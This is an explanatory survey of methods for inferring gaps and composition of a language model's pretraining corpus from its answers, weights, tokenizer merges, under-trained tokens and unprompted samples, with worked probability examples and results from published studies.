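# Inferring what a training corpus is missing from how a model behaves

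## What does it mean for a corpus to be missing something, and what could behaviour show?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, which is also the source of most of what it can state about the world. Developers rarely publish that text, so outsiders who want to know whether it covered a given subject, language or year have to infer this from the finished model. They can use its answers and errors, the probabilities it assigns and, if the developer releases them, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Gaps in the corpus also matter for safety, because developers train a model to be helpful, honest and safe only after it has learned from the corpus, and that later training may carry over poorly to subjects and languages that the corpus hardly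 covered.

A coverage gap is a subject, period, language or fact that is absent from the pretraining corpus or too rare in it for the model to learn. What counts as a gap depends on the model as well as the text, since larger models learn rarer facts. Well-covered subjects can also contain gaps. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 201 models 1,400 questions of graded obscurity. For things with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding or opening year only 47% of the time. Li's explanation is that web pages mention a famous bridge thousands of times but give its opening year in few of those mentions, so each fact has to appear often enough itself for a model to learn it.

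### How a model is trained, and who sees the text

In pretraining, software splits the corpus into tokens (words or fragments of words). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This reduces the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Researchers often report this loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10 on that text, and a lower perplexity means the text was easier for the model to predict. Low perplexity alone does not show that a text was in the corpus, because a legal disclaimer or a nursery rhyme with one word changed is easy to predict even if the corpus did not contain it.

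Training continues after pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models are pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. Next, they are fine-tuned on example answers, tuned on pairs of better and worse answers, and trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good output. Alignment training is the part of this later training that teaches a model to be helpful, honest and safe. A model can learn facts at any stage, but it learns habits such as when to guess and when to decline mostly in the last ones. An outsider who questions a finished model sees the combined effect of all the stages.

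The late stages of training also disturb a model's calibration, which outsiders would like to use as evidence. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often they are true. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that pretraining tends to produce a weak form of calibration because training would not yet have settled if simply scaling the model's higher probabilities up or down would lower the loss. The paper reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The confidence of a freshly pretrained model is thus better evidence than that of a chat product, but outsiders usually get the chat product.

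Most gaps lie in the long tail, the many facts, names and topics that each appear only a few times. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe a steep power law, in which a small share of facts accounts for most mentions. They sort the tail into low-resource languages and dialects, cultures with little presence online, specialist fields, and periods that are too recent or too poorly digitised.

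Reading the corpus would settle most questions about what it lacks, but few developers allow it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items. Five items cover the training data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas, outside access to it, and a description full enough to rebuild it. The average score on those five was 15%, and eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored zero. Wan and colleagues point to copyright litigation as an incentive for secrecy (Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion), but that cannot be the whole explanation, since IBM disclosed all five. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download their flagship models but disclosed only the size of the training data among the five items. Across all 100 items, the average score was 41, down from 58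 a year earlier, though several items also became stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, summary page, 2025).

### Five causes of one wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. These wrong answers have at least five possible causes, only one of which is that the corpus did not contain the date. The date may instead have been present but too rare to learn, or beyond what a model of that size could hold. The model may have learned it and failed to recall it, or later training may have taught the model to withhold it.

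The simplest case is a fact that is absent from the corpus, such as a person's birthday. A birthday can't be inferred from other facts about the person, so training on other text can't supply it. A model that answers anyway will almost always be wrong, because 364 of the 365 possible dates are incorrect.

A fact can be too rare for a given model to learn even if a search of the corpus finds hundreds of mentions, because no fixed number of mentions is enough. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up 20% of the mix, a model with 70 million parameters (weights) stayed near zero accuracy on them, even in a run long enough to show it each biography about 3,000 times. Once the share passed about 30%, models of the same size began to learn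 them. Gu and colleagues found a similar jump in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compare the process to packing a knapsack. A model has limited capacity, and training uses it for whatever lowers the overall loss most, so a subject can get almost none until its share of the mix, or the size of the model, crosses a threshold.

Researchers disagree about how much a model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li earlier found 2 bits when the model saw each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. At 2 to 3.6 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters holds about 14 to 25 billion bits. Li estimates that one founding year takes up about 9 bits, but grammar, code and everything else must fit in the same space. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026),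 in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that such figures understate what the architecture can do, because the earlier experiments trained too briefly and tuned their settings too little. They showed tiny one-layer models each fact up to 40,000 times, and found that the width needed to memorise a set of facts grew only with the logarithm of their number, up to 49,920 facts. This result leaves out the table that stores a vector for every entity, which still grows with the number of entities. It also has limited relevance to the long tail, where a fact may appear only a handful of times in the whole corpus. Too few repetitions will probably keep a model from learning such facts well before it runs out of room.

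A model may also have learned a fact but be unable to produce it on request. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that can name the club where Oasis played their first gig, but not the band that played its first gig at that club. They call a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one it learned it from, and recalled if the model can produce it when the question is reworded or reversed. In their experiment on facts from Wikipedia, the strongest models failed at recall far more often than at encoding. Decoding, the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities, can make this failure more likely. Badhe and colleagues note that common settings discard unlikely tokens, which often include the right name for an obscure thing.

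Withholding comes from later training. Li's benchmark gives no credit for refusals, and Claude Opus's score on it fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8. Taken at face value, those scores would mean that the model had shrunk from about 1.3 trillion parameters to 236 billion. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals, and estimates that refusal policy can hide tens of percentage points of facts that a model could otherwise supply. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined also give no credit for "I don't know", so tuning a model to do well on them teaches it to guess. Depending on how its developer trained it, a model may therefore decline to state a fact that was in its corpus or confidently give a date for a birthday that was not.

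Some errors don't come from a missing fact. A model may repeat a popular falsehood that its corpus contains. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors of this kind to a poor fit between the model and the task, which is worse because the model receives tokens rather than letters.

### Why a correct answer does not prove presence

Right answers can also mislead, though less often, because a model can infer a fact from others it has learned, or guess it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, dropped a set of questions about which continent a landmark is on because the answer was Antarctica for 74% of them. A model whose corpus never mentioned any of the landmarks could have scored 74% by always answering Antarctica.

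Careful test-writers therefore choose facts that no one could work out. Li excluded machine-learning researchers, because their field is too easy to guess, and gave full credit for the others only when the model named the right field and a real paper, system, institution or co-author. Even so, typical models answered about 8% of the most obscure questions correctly and the best models 22 to 28%. Li attributes part of this to luck or partly informed guessing. Calderon and colleagues use the category "inference without encoding" for facts that a model cannot reproduce in their original context but gets right when it reasons at length first, though they allow that their test may have missed some encoded facts. A correct answer to a hard, arbitrary question is still much stronger evidence that the fact was in the corpus than a wrong answer is that it was missing, because a model can fail on a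 fact in its corpus for many reasons but has few ways of getting an absent one right.

### The inference in numbers

Since one answer fits several causes, the task is to update a probability, and Bayes' rule says how. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, before any test, the chance that a certain fact is absent from the corpus is 0.2. If it is absent, the model answers wrongly with probability 0.95. If it is present, the model still answers wrongly with probability 0.3, for any of the other reasons. After one wrong answer:

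P(absent | wrong) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.19 / 0.43 ≈ 0.44

The wrong answer has more than doubled the chance of absence, and presence is still the better bet. Now suppose the investigator runs a different test, which the model fails with probability 0.95 if the fact is absent and only 0.05 if it is present. It might be a request to complete the very passage in which the fact would have appeared. If the model fails this too:

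P(absent | both failed) = (0.44 × 0.95) / (0.44 × 0.95 + 0.56 × 0.05) ≈ 0.94

When a fact is absent from the corpus, the model fails each test with probability 0.95. The tests differ in how often the model fails when the fact is present. The ratio of these two probabilities determines how much a failure changes the estimate. It is about 3 for the plain question and 19 for the completion, so failing the completion is stronger evidence that the fact is absent. Asking the same question ten more times adds very little evidence, because the model will keep failing whether the fact is absent or is encoded but can't be recalled in that wording.

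The result depends on the inputs. The figure of 0.05 assumes that the model encoded nearly everything in its corpus, because the test directly detects only whether the model encoded a fact, not whether the corpus contained it. If half of the present facts were too rare to learn, they would fail the completion test as well, the 0.05 would become 0.5, and the final answer would drop from 0.94 to 0.60. Refusals also weaken the evidence if the investigator counts them as failures. If the model refuses so often that present facts fail the first question 60% of the time, one failure raises the chance of absence only from 0.2 to 0.28. The result also depends on the prior. For a fact that almost any large crawl of the web would include, with a prior chance of absence of 0.01, the two original failures raise that chance only to about 0.38.

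### Models whose text anyone can search

An investigator can estimate numbers like 0.95 and 0.3 by taking a model whose corpus is public, searching the corpus for a large set of facts, and counting how often the model fails on the facts that are present and on those that are absent. Open-corpus models therefore serve as the check on every method of finding gaps. Merullo and colleagues used two of them, OLMo with its corpus Dolma and GPT-J with its corpus the Pile. They counted some 10,000 terms through about 2 trillion tokens of Dolma, which took roughly a day on 900 processors, and tested whether measurements inside one model could predict how often terms occurred in the other's corpus. The newer Olmo 3 comes with the text from every stage of its training and with checkpoints saved along the way, so a researcher can also look for when in training an answer first appears. Marin, Apertus and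 K2-V2 are other recent models with published data. Some researchers also build models with known gaps by deliberately leaving chosen material out of the corpus.

The check's string search can miss a fact that the corpus states in other words or in another language, and two names can appear in the same passage without having the relation the question asks about. The difference in scale is a larger problem. The biggest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, while Li's rough estimate for GPT-5.5 is the equivalent of 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. A model that much larger will have learned rarer facts, and its developer will have trained it differently on when to answer. Failure rates from an open-corpus model are therefore a starting estimate for a closed one and may be very inaccurate.

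## Can the make-up of a corpus be read from the finished model?

The make-up of a corpus can be partly read from the finished model. Researchers can often estimate how frequently a name appeared in the corpus to within a factor of ten. They can work out the mix of languages a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) was trained on far more precisely. Showing that something was missing is harder, because rare material also leaves almost no trace in the model.

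### Frequency and accuracy

The more often a fact appears in a corpus, the better a model usually answers questions about it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured this on models with public corpora. For each question in a trivia set, the paper counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The largest version of BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when 10 documents mentioned both names, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Harder questions don't explain the gap, because on a second set of questions, human raters given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on those with the fewest documents.

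Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the documents caused the accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages, then trained it again without the documents that matched a sample of the questions (about 30% of the corpus). Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had matched many documents but barely changed on those that had matched few, because the first model could hardly answer them either. Someone comparing the two models could have detected the loss of a well-covered subject but not of a rare one.

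The document counts are rough. In a hand check of 300 questions, only a third of the matching documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% were partly relevant. The study also dropped questions with no matching documents, on the assumption that the matching software had failed, so its results don't directly cover facts missing from the corpus.

For closed corpora, researchers use substitutes for these counts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used a subject's popularity as a proxy for how often the web discusses it, and found that ten models did poorly on questions about the less popular subjects in a set of about 14,000 questions. Researchers can also count in a public corpus instead. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the trivia questions by number of matching documents in each of five public corpora and found nearly the same order every time, with rank correlations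 between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would mean the same order). A count from a public corpus is therefore a good first guess for a closed one that also draws on the English web. It would fail where a developer had deliberately removed something, which is often what an outsider most wants to know.

Estimating how many times a word appeared in a corpus from a model's accuracy on that word requires some knowledge of the model. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model gives a higher probability to "The cat is sleeping on the mat" than to "The boat is sleeping on the mat", using words whose frequency in the model's corpus is known. Scores for 16 small models fell steadily as the words became rarer. However, on words that appeared the same number of times, models trained on 100 million words did better than models trained on 10 million, and scores varied most between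 model designs on the rarest words.

A model's wrong answers may also indicate how often its corpus mentions different things. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) hypothesizes that a model asked which of two things is larger or older tends to pick the one its corpus mentions more, regardless of which answer is correct. If so, consistently picking France over other countries would suggest that the corpus mentions France more often, though it would not show that the other countries were missing.

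### Estimating frequencies from the weights

When the weights are public, an investigator can look at how a model computes an answer as well as whether the answer is right. Merullo and colleagues used a measurement called a linear relational embedding. Inside a model, each token is represented by a vector, a long list of numbers that successive layers transform. Take the sentence "Miles Davis plays the", which the model should complete with "trumpet". Let s be the vector for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o the vector in the last layer from which the model produces the next word. The computation that leads from s to o, written F, is complicated, and it also depends on the rest of the prompt, c. For some relations, though, one simple formula approximates it for nearly every subject:

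o = F(s, c) ≈ W s + b

W is a matrix and b a vector, and both stay the same for all musicians and their instruments. To find them, the researchers take eight examples of the relation and compute how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. This table of slopes is the Jacobian, ∂F/∂s. Then:

W = average of ∂F/∂s over the examples

b = average of F(s, c) − (∂F/∂s) s over the examples

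This W comes out too small, so they multiply it by a constant chosen for each relation.

The main measure of quality is the causality score. The researchers use the fitted formula to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model should name someone else's instrument, such as the guitar. The score is the share of such edits that change the answer as intended. A high score means the model handles the relation in this simple way.

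Merullo and colleagues compared the scores with counts from the corpora for 24 relations. In the OLMo models, the causality score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and answers appeared together. The correlation was weaker with counts of subjects alone (0.66) or answers alone (0.59). Scores were consistently above 0.9 once the average number of joint appearances passed about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, for which they could test checkpoints saved during training, it did not matter whether a relation reached the threshold early or late.

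A model can recall facts correctly even when the score is low. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the causality score for that relation was 44%, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included a few examples. Few names reach the thresholds. *LMEnt* (2025) counts 7.3 million entities (people, places and other named things) in an open corpus of 3.6 billion tokens, and only about 13,000 appear more than 1,000 times. Dolma is some 500 times larger, so more names would reach the thresholds there, but most of the rarer ones would still fall short.

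Merullo and colleagues estimated how often a term appeared in the corpus by fitting a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the scores for the linear formula, the log probability of the right answer and the language model's accuracy. They tested it on relations left out of the fit. For answer terms, such as "The Beatles", about 70% of estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. The average error was 2.1 on a natural-log scale, so a typical estimate was too high or too low by a factor of about 8. With only log probabilities and accuracy as inputs, the error was 4.2, or a factor of about 67.

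They then applied the version fitted on OLMo to GPT-J, correcting only for the difference in the amount of training text. An outsider faces the same situation with a model whose weights are public but whose corpus is not. The method placed 65% of answer terms within a factor of ten, compared with 42% for a version based on log probabilities and 31% for always guessing the average. It worked less well in the other direction: a version fitted on GPT-J placed 49% within that range on OLMo, compared with 41% for each of the alternatives.

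The number of times a subject and its answer appear together is more useful for finding coverage gaps, but the method estimates it poorly. On GPT-J, it got 76% of these counts within a factor of ten, compared with 57% for guessing the average. On OLMo, the figures were 68% and 67%. All four figures varied widely between relations, and Merullo and colleagues regard the gain as slight.

Individual estimates can also be very wrong. Princess Diana's name appeared 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus, but the researchers estimated 5,826 through Prince William and 131 through Prince Harry. The second figure would wrongly suggest a gap in the corpus. They estimated 974,550 for the constellation Boötes, which appeared 2,817 times, an error that could hide a real shortage. The researchers also fitted the method only to terms that appeared more than once, so the fit included no terms that were completely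 absent. And they did not compare the method with looking up the same term in a public corpus. Such corpora agree so closely that a lookup would probably be hard to beat for ordinary facts.

### How a tokenizer records its training text

Developers usually build the tokenizer before the model, from a smaller sample of text. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes (for English, in effect, single letters). It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often within words, merges them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. The ordered list of merges therefore shows which strings were frequent in the sample.

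Take an invented corpus of 15 words: nine English ones ("the" six times, "then" twice and "he" once) and six German ones ("der" five times and "er" once). The first four merges are:

| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 9 | he |
| 2 | t + he | 8 | the |
| 3 | e + r | 6 | er |
| 4 | d + er | 5 | der |

If training stops here, "then" has no token of its own, even though it is in the corpus. So a missing token shows only that a string was too rare to be added to the list.

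The order of the merges also limits what the mix of languages can have been. Suppose an outsider has this list and a sample of each language, but doesn't know x, the share of words that were English (in fact 0.6). In the English sample, "t" comes before "he" in 8 of 9 words. In the German sample, every word contains "e" followed by "r". Since the tokenizer merged "t" + "he" before "e" + "r", (8/9)x must be at least 1 − x, so x is at least 0.53. It also merged "d" + "er" (in 5 of 6 German words) before "the" + "n" (in 2 of 9 English words), so (5/6)(1 − x) must be at least (2/9)x, and x is at most 0.79.

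Hayase, Liu and colleagues did the same with real tokenizers in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024). Each merge gives a large set of inequalities like these, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the shares that violate them least. On tokenizers they trained on mixtures of 112 languages, the typical error was about 0.01 percentage points. For five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, it was about 1.4 points, because these share most of their vocabulary. The result also depends on having the right samples. When they used Wikipedia text in place of web text for ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points.

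The method was also applied to commercial tokenizers, where it estimated 3.2% non-English text for GPT-3.5 and 39% for GPT-4o, including 68 languages with at least 0.1% each. For Meta's first Llama model, it put Chinese, Arabic and Hindi at 0.0%. This fits Meta's account that the Wikipedia part of the corpus covered 20 languages, all in Latin or Cyrillic script. The method correctly identified this gap, but the gap was very large.

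The text used to train a tokenizer may differ from the text used to train the model. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23% of the text for Llama's tokenizer, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model. Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer are copied from GPT-3.5's, so they are evidence about OpenAI's text rather than Meta's.

A tokenizer can also show what a developer failed to remove. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six experts classified the Chinese tokens of three or more characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary and judged 46.6% of them to be spam or other unwanted text, mostly from gambling and pornography. Zhang and colleagues also estimated how often such strings occurred from the tokens' numbers, because tokens created earlier have lower numbers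 and are usually more frequent. They estimated that 3.1% of the Chinese text in mC4, a public corpus, was of this kind, and the true figure was 2.1%. For GPT-4o, they estimated that pages related to one adult film actress made up about 0.5% of the Chinese data, an estimate that nobody outside OpenAI can check. The method also worked poorly on Dolma, where only 60 to 69% of the true frequencies fell within the range predicted from other corpora, compared with at least 96% for the three other corpora tested.

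### Under-trained tokens

If a string was common in the text used to train the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model, the model barely learns to use the resulting token. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which comes from an online username. Such tokens can cause a model to produce garbled or unrelated text. They are also unusually direct evidence of a gap in the model's training text, because the vocabulary shows that the string appeared in the tokenizer's text, while the model's weights or behaviour suggest that it was scarce in the model's own.

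*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) uses a model's weights to find tokens that were rare or absent in its training data. Each token has an embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. A token that never appears gets no updates to offset the shrinking, so its embedding drifts towards zero. In OLMo, for which the true counts are public, the size of the embedding closely tracked how often each token had appeared, from the rarest tokens to the most common. Land and Bartolo also prompted each model they tested to repeat its most suspicious tokens, and counted those to which it gave a probability below 1%. These typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary.

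Comparing models that share a tokenizer shows the effect of the training corpus. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on the Pile, and it had 200 confirmed under-trained tokens, compared with 49 and 67 in two versions of GPT-2. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were both trained on the Pile, and the model had only 10. OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer but was trained on Dolma, and it had 178.

Not every under-trained token points to missing text. Some are leftovers from merging. In the example above, if the corpus had not contained the word "he", the token "he" would never appear after "t" and "he" had merged, even though every "the" contains those letters. Differences in how developers process line breaks can also leave tokens under-trained. A token may also come from very little text. Land and Bartolo traced several Swiss German tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to a single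 file of solutions to a word game. The absence of that file is almost no evidence of how well the corpus covered Swiss German.

Closed models can still be tested by asking them to repeat a string. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o correctly repeated 54% of the unwanted Chinese tokens and 96% of ordinary ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose vocabulary has no such tokens, repeated all of them. GPT-4o's failures have at least two possible causes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the spam was in the pretraining corpus but not in the later training stages. Alternatively, OpenAI may have filtered it out after building the tokenizer, so that it was missing from the pretraining corpus too. The failures alone don't show which explanation is correct.

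A model's weights can help here, but the conclusions drawn from them can be disputed. OpenAI later released gpt-oss, an open-weight model with an extended version of GPT-4o's tokenizer. The post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* examined its parameters and concluded that GPT-5's training text included phrases from adult websites. A commenter objected that many things affect the size of an embedding, and that the argument from shrinking assumes weight decay was applied in a particular way, which an outsider would first have to confirm.

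### Rare tokens and single datasets

Tokenizers may also show whether one particular dataset was in their training text. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) starts from a simplified model in which a string becomes a token if its total count in the corpus reaches a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 1,000, a website uses an odd product name 200 times, and the rest of the corpus contains it 900 times. The name becomes a token only if the corpus includes the website. Common words become tokens either way, so they don't help determine whether the website was included.

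Jain and colleagues train 8 to 20 tokenizers on random halves of similar text to find out which tokens are rare. They measure how much of a website's text falls on rare tokens in the tokenizer under study, and compare this with the result for tokenizers that were not trained on the site. They tested the method on 4,133 websites, half of which were in the tokenizer's training data. Given one site from the training data and one from outside it, the method ranked them correctly 75% of the time for a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 87.5% for one of 200,000, about the size of GPT-4o's. The best earlier method scored 69% and 77%.

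The method is much better at confirming presence than absence. If the investigator sets it to wrongly flag only 1% of the sites that were not used, it detects 36.8% of those that were, with the larger vocabulary. Suppose that a site had an even chance of being in the tokenizer's text. A flag raises that chance to about 97%. No flag lowers it only to 39%:

P(included | no flag) = (0.5 × 0.632) / (0.5 × 0.632 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.39

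Unlike the estimates of language shares, this method does not use the order of the merges. Jain and colleagues found that merge order identified single websites little better than chance, probably because one site is too small to change which common pairs come first. They tested only one type of tokenizer and one English corpus, and they assumed that the investigator knows how the developer trained the tokenizer.

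### Sampling without a topic

An investigator can also let a model write without giving it a subject. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate its corpus, so the topics it writes about should reflect what the corpus contained. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 models short neutral openings such as "Actually," and collected 16,000 samples from each. Programming and mathematics made up 52% of the text from the gpt-oss models. Literature was the most common topic for Llama models (9%), and DeepSeek models wrote about religion more than the others (4.6%, compared with less than 0.05% for gpt-oss). Qwen models often produced multiple-choice questions, which Kwon and Zou suspect came from exam material in the models' training data.

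The gpt-oss result fits the model card (the developer's technical description), in which OpenAI describes a focus on science, technology, mathematics and coding. But these models had all been through later training, which also affects the samples. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) uses vague openings such as "The" to recover material from fine-tuning. After such an opening, the original model spreads its probability over many continuations, so even a small change from later training can determine the topic. Some of the programming in the gpt-oss samples may therefore come from training on coding problems after pretraining.

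Some samples are good evidence that a particular text was in the training corpus. One from Llama contained links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts that turned out to exist, and the model is unlikely to have produced working addresses by chance. Others are ambiguous. A DeepSeek model wrote a mathematics question with an answer labelled as coming from "gpt", which Kwon and Zou note could be a memorised training example or an invented one.

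A topic's absence from the samples is weak evidence that the corpus lacked it, because direct questions can bring out material that a model rarely produces unprompted. The gpt-oss models wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of samples, but according to Kwon and Zou they do not necessarily do worse than other models on tests of law.

A sample of a model's output can also be too small to include rare topics. If a topic makes up a share p of what a model writes, the chance that n samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a fact appears in 10,000 documents out of a billion, and the model reproduces topics in exact proportion to its corpus, the chance that 16,000 samples never mention the fact is about 85%. Yet BLOOM correctly answered more than half of the trivia questions about facts that appeared in 10,000 documents. Real samples are even less complete. Algayres and colleagues cite earlier work showing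 that text written by models overuses frequent words and loses part of the long tail.

### Which access each method needs

| Method | What the investigator needs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas (Merullo and colleagues) | Weights, and facts with known answers | How often a term appeared in the model's text |
| Order of merges (Hayase and colleagues) | Merge list, and sample text for each language or category | Shares of languages and text types in the tokenizer's text |
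| Token numbers (Zhang and colleagues) | Numbered vocabulary | How often a string appeared in the tokenizer's text |
| Rare tokens (Jain and colleagues) | Vocabulary, the dataset in question and similar text | Whether the dataset was in the tokenizer's text |
| Size of embeddings (Land and Bartolo) | Weights | Which tokens were scarce in the model's text |
| Repeating strings (Land and Bartolo) | Outputs, and a list of suspicious strings | Which tokens the model handles badly |
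| Unprompted samples (Kwon and Zou) | Outputs, without the formatting that marks a chat | Which topics the model writes about most |

Developers of closed models often publish the tokenizer so that customers can estimate the cost of their queries, but they don't have to publish all of it. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that software can split text into tokens without the merge list, which contains more information about the training text than the vocabulary alone. Anthropic published a tokenizer for Claude 2 but not for Claude 3. When the tokenizer is closed, an outsider has only the model's outputs, often only through a chat interface. Kwon and Zou found that chat formatting disrupts unprompted sampling, because a model that receives "Let's think step by step" as a user's message tends to respond with a question about what the user would like to think about.

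## Does a wrong answer or a refusal mean that the fact was absent?

A wrong answer or a refusal is weak evidence that a fact was absent from the corpus. Models often give wrong answers about facts that appear word for word in their corpora, and some models refuse to discuss events they have accurate information about.

### Finding errors without a list of gaps

An outsider rarely has a list of facts that a corpus might lack, so they start by searching for the model's errors. Testing a model on a whole encyclopedia would cost too much. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses stochastic error ascent, a method that chooses where to look next based on the errors already found. It searches a collection of 7.1 million English Wikipedia articles, divided into 28.8 million paragraphs.

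The search begins with 40 paragraphs drawn from 13 broad categories. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rewords them, so that the result doesn't depend on one awkward wording. If the model under test gets more than half of a paragraph's 25 questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error". The search then finds articles similar in meaning to the source errors and, from those articles, retrieves the 50 paragraphs closest to each source error. It picks 40 of the results at random as the next batch. It also records which paragraphs led to which, and drops a source error if the paragraphs it led to have an average error rate below 50%. The loop continues until the budget runs out.

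Song and colleagues compared stochastic error ascent with two other automated methods. On the same budget, it found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, in which a language model makes up test tasks from its own knowledge. That figure is only a rough guide, because it compares failed paragraphs with failed tasks. The other method, AutoBencher, also draws its questions from Wikipedia. With equal numbers of questions, the average error rate across the tested models was 38% for stochastic error ascent and 30% for AutoBencher, and stochastic error ascent cost about a ninth as much per error found. Five students checked the answers to 1,000 of the generated questions against the source paragraphs and found them all correct.

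The method finds errors but doesn't identify their causes. Song and colleagues conclude that the recurring weaknesses require better data coverage, but their experiment doesn't test this. All the questions came from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their corpora, so missing text is one of the less likely explanations. A cluster of errors on one subject could also mean that its facts are rare in the corpus or hard to recall. Because the search is designed to move towards a model's weakest areas, its error rates don't show how often the model is wrong in general.

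### Encoding and recall

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark that tests encoding and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. They chose facts with a single correct answer that would be hard to guess.

Each fact has ten questions, two of which test encoding. One gives the model the article's text up to the point where the answer should appear, typically about 100 words, and asks it to complete the sentence. The other gives the same text but ends with a question. Four more test recall without the text. Two are direct and ask for the thing the article mentions later, such as the club where Oasis played their first gig. Two are reversed and ask for the thing it mentions earlier, in this case the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions.

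The model answers each question eight times. The score for a question q leaves out refusals and answers that are too vague to grade:

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

The definitions then use a threshold of 0.5:

A fact is encoded if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of its two encoding questions (∃).

A fact is known if g(q) > 0.5 for all four of its recall questions (∀).

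The difference is deliberate. Reproducing a fact in one setting is enough to show that the model stored it, whereas a fact that the model can use reliably should not depend on the wording or direction of the question. Calderon and colleagues test encoding without "thinking" (reasoning that the model writes out before its answer), because a model might otherwise work out a fact that it had not stored. They test knowledge both with and without thinking, which gives five profiles:

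| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

One study tested 13 models. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without thinking. Even with thinking, they failed to recall 11 to 12%. So when one of these models gives a wrong answer about something in Wikipedia, it has usually stored the fact.

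Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model has to pass only one of two questions for a fact to count as encoded, but all four recall questions for it to count as known. If a model passed each recall question for 92% of facts and its failures were independent, it would count as knowing only 72% of the facts (0.92⁴). But even under a less strict test that counted only the direct questions, GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of the facts it had encoded.

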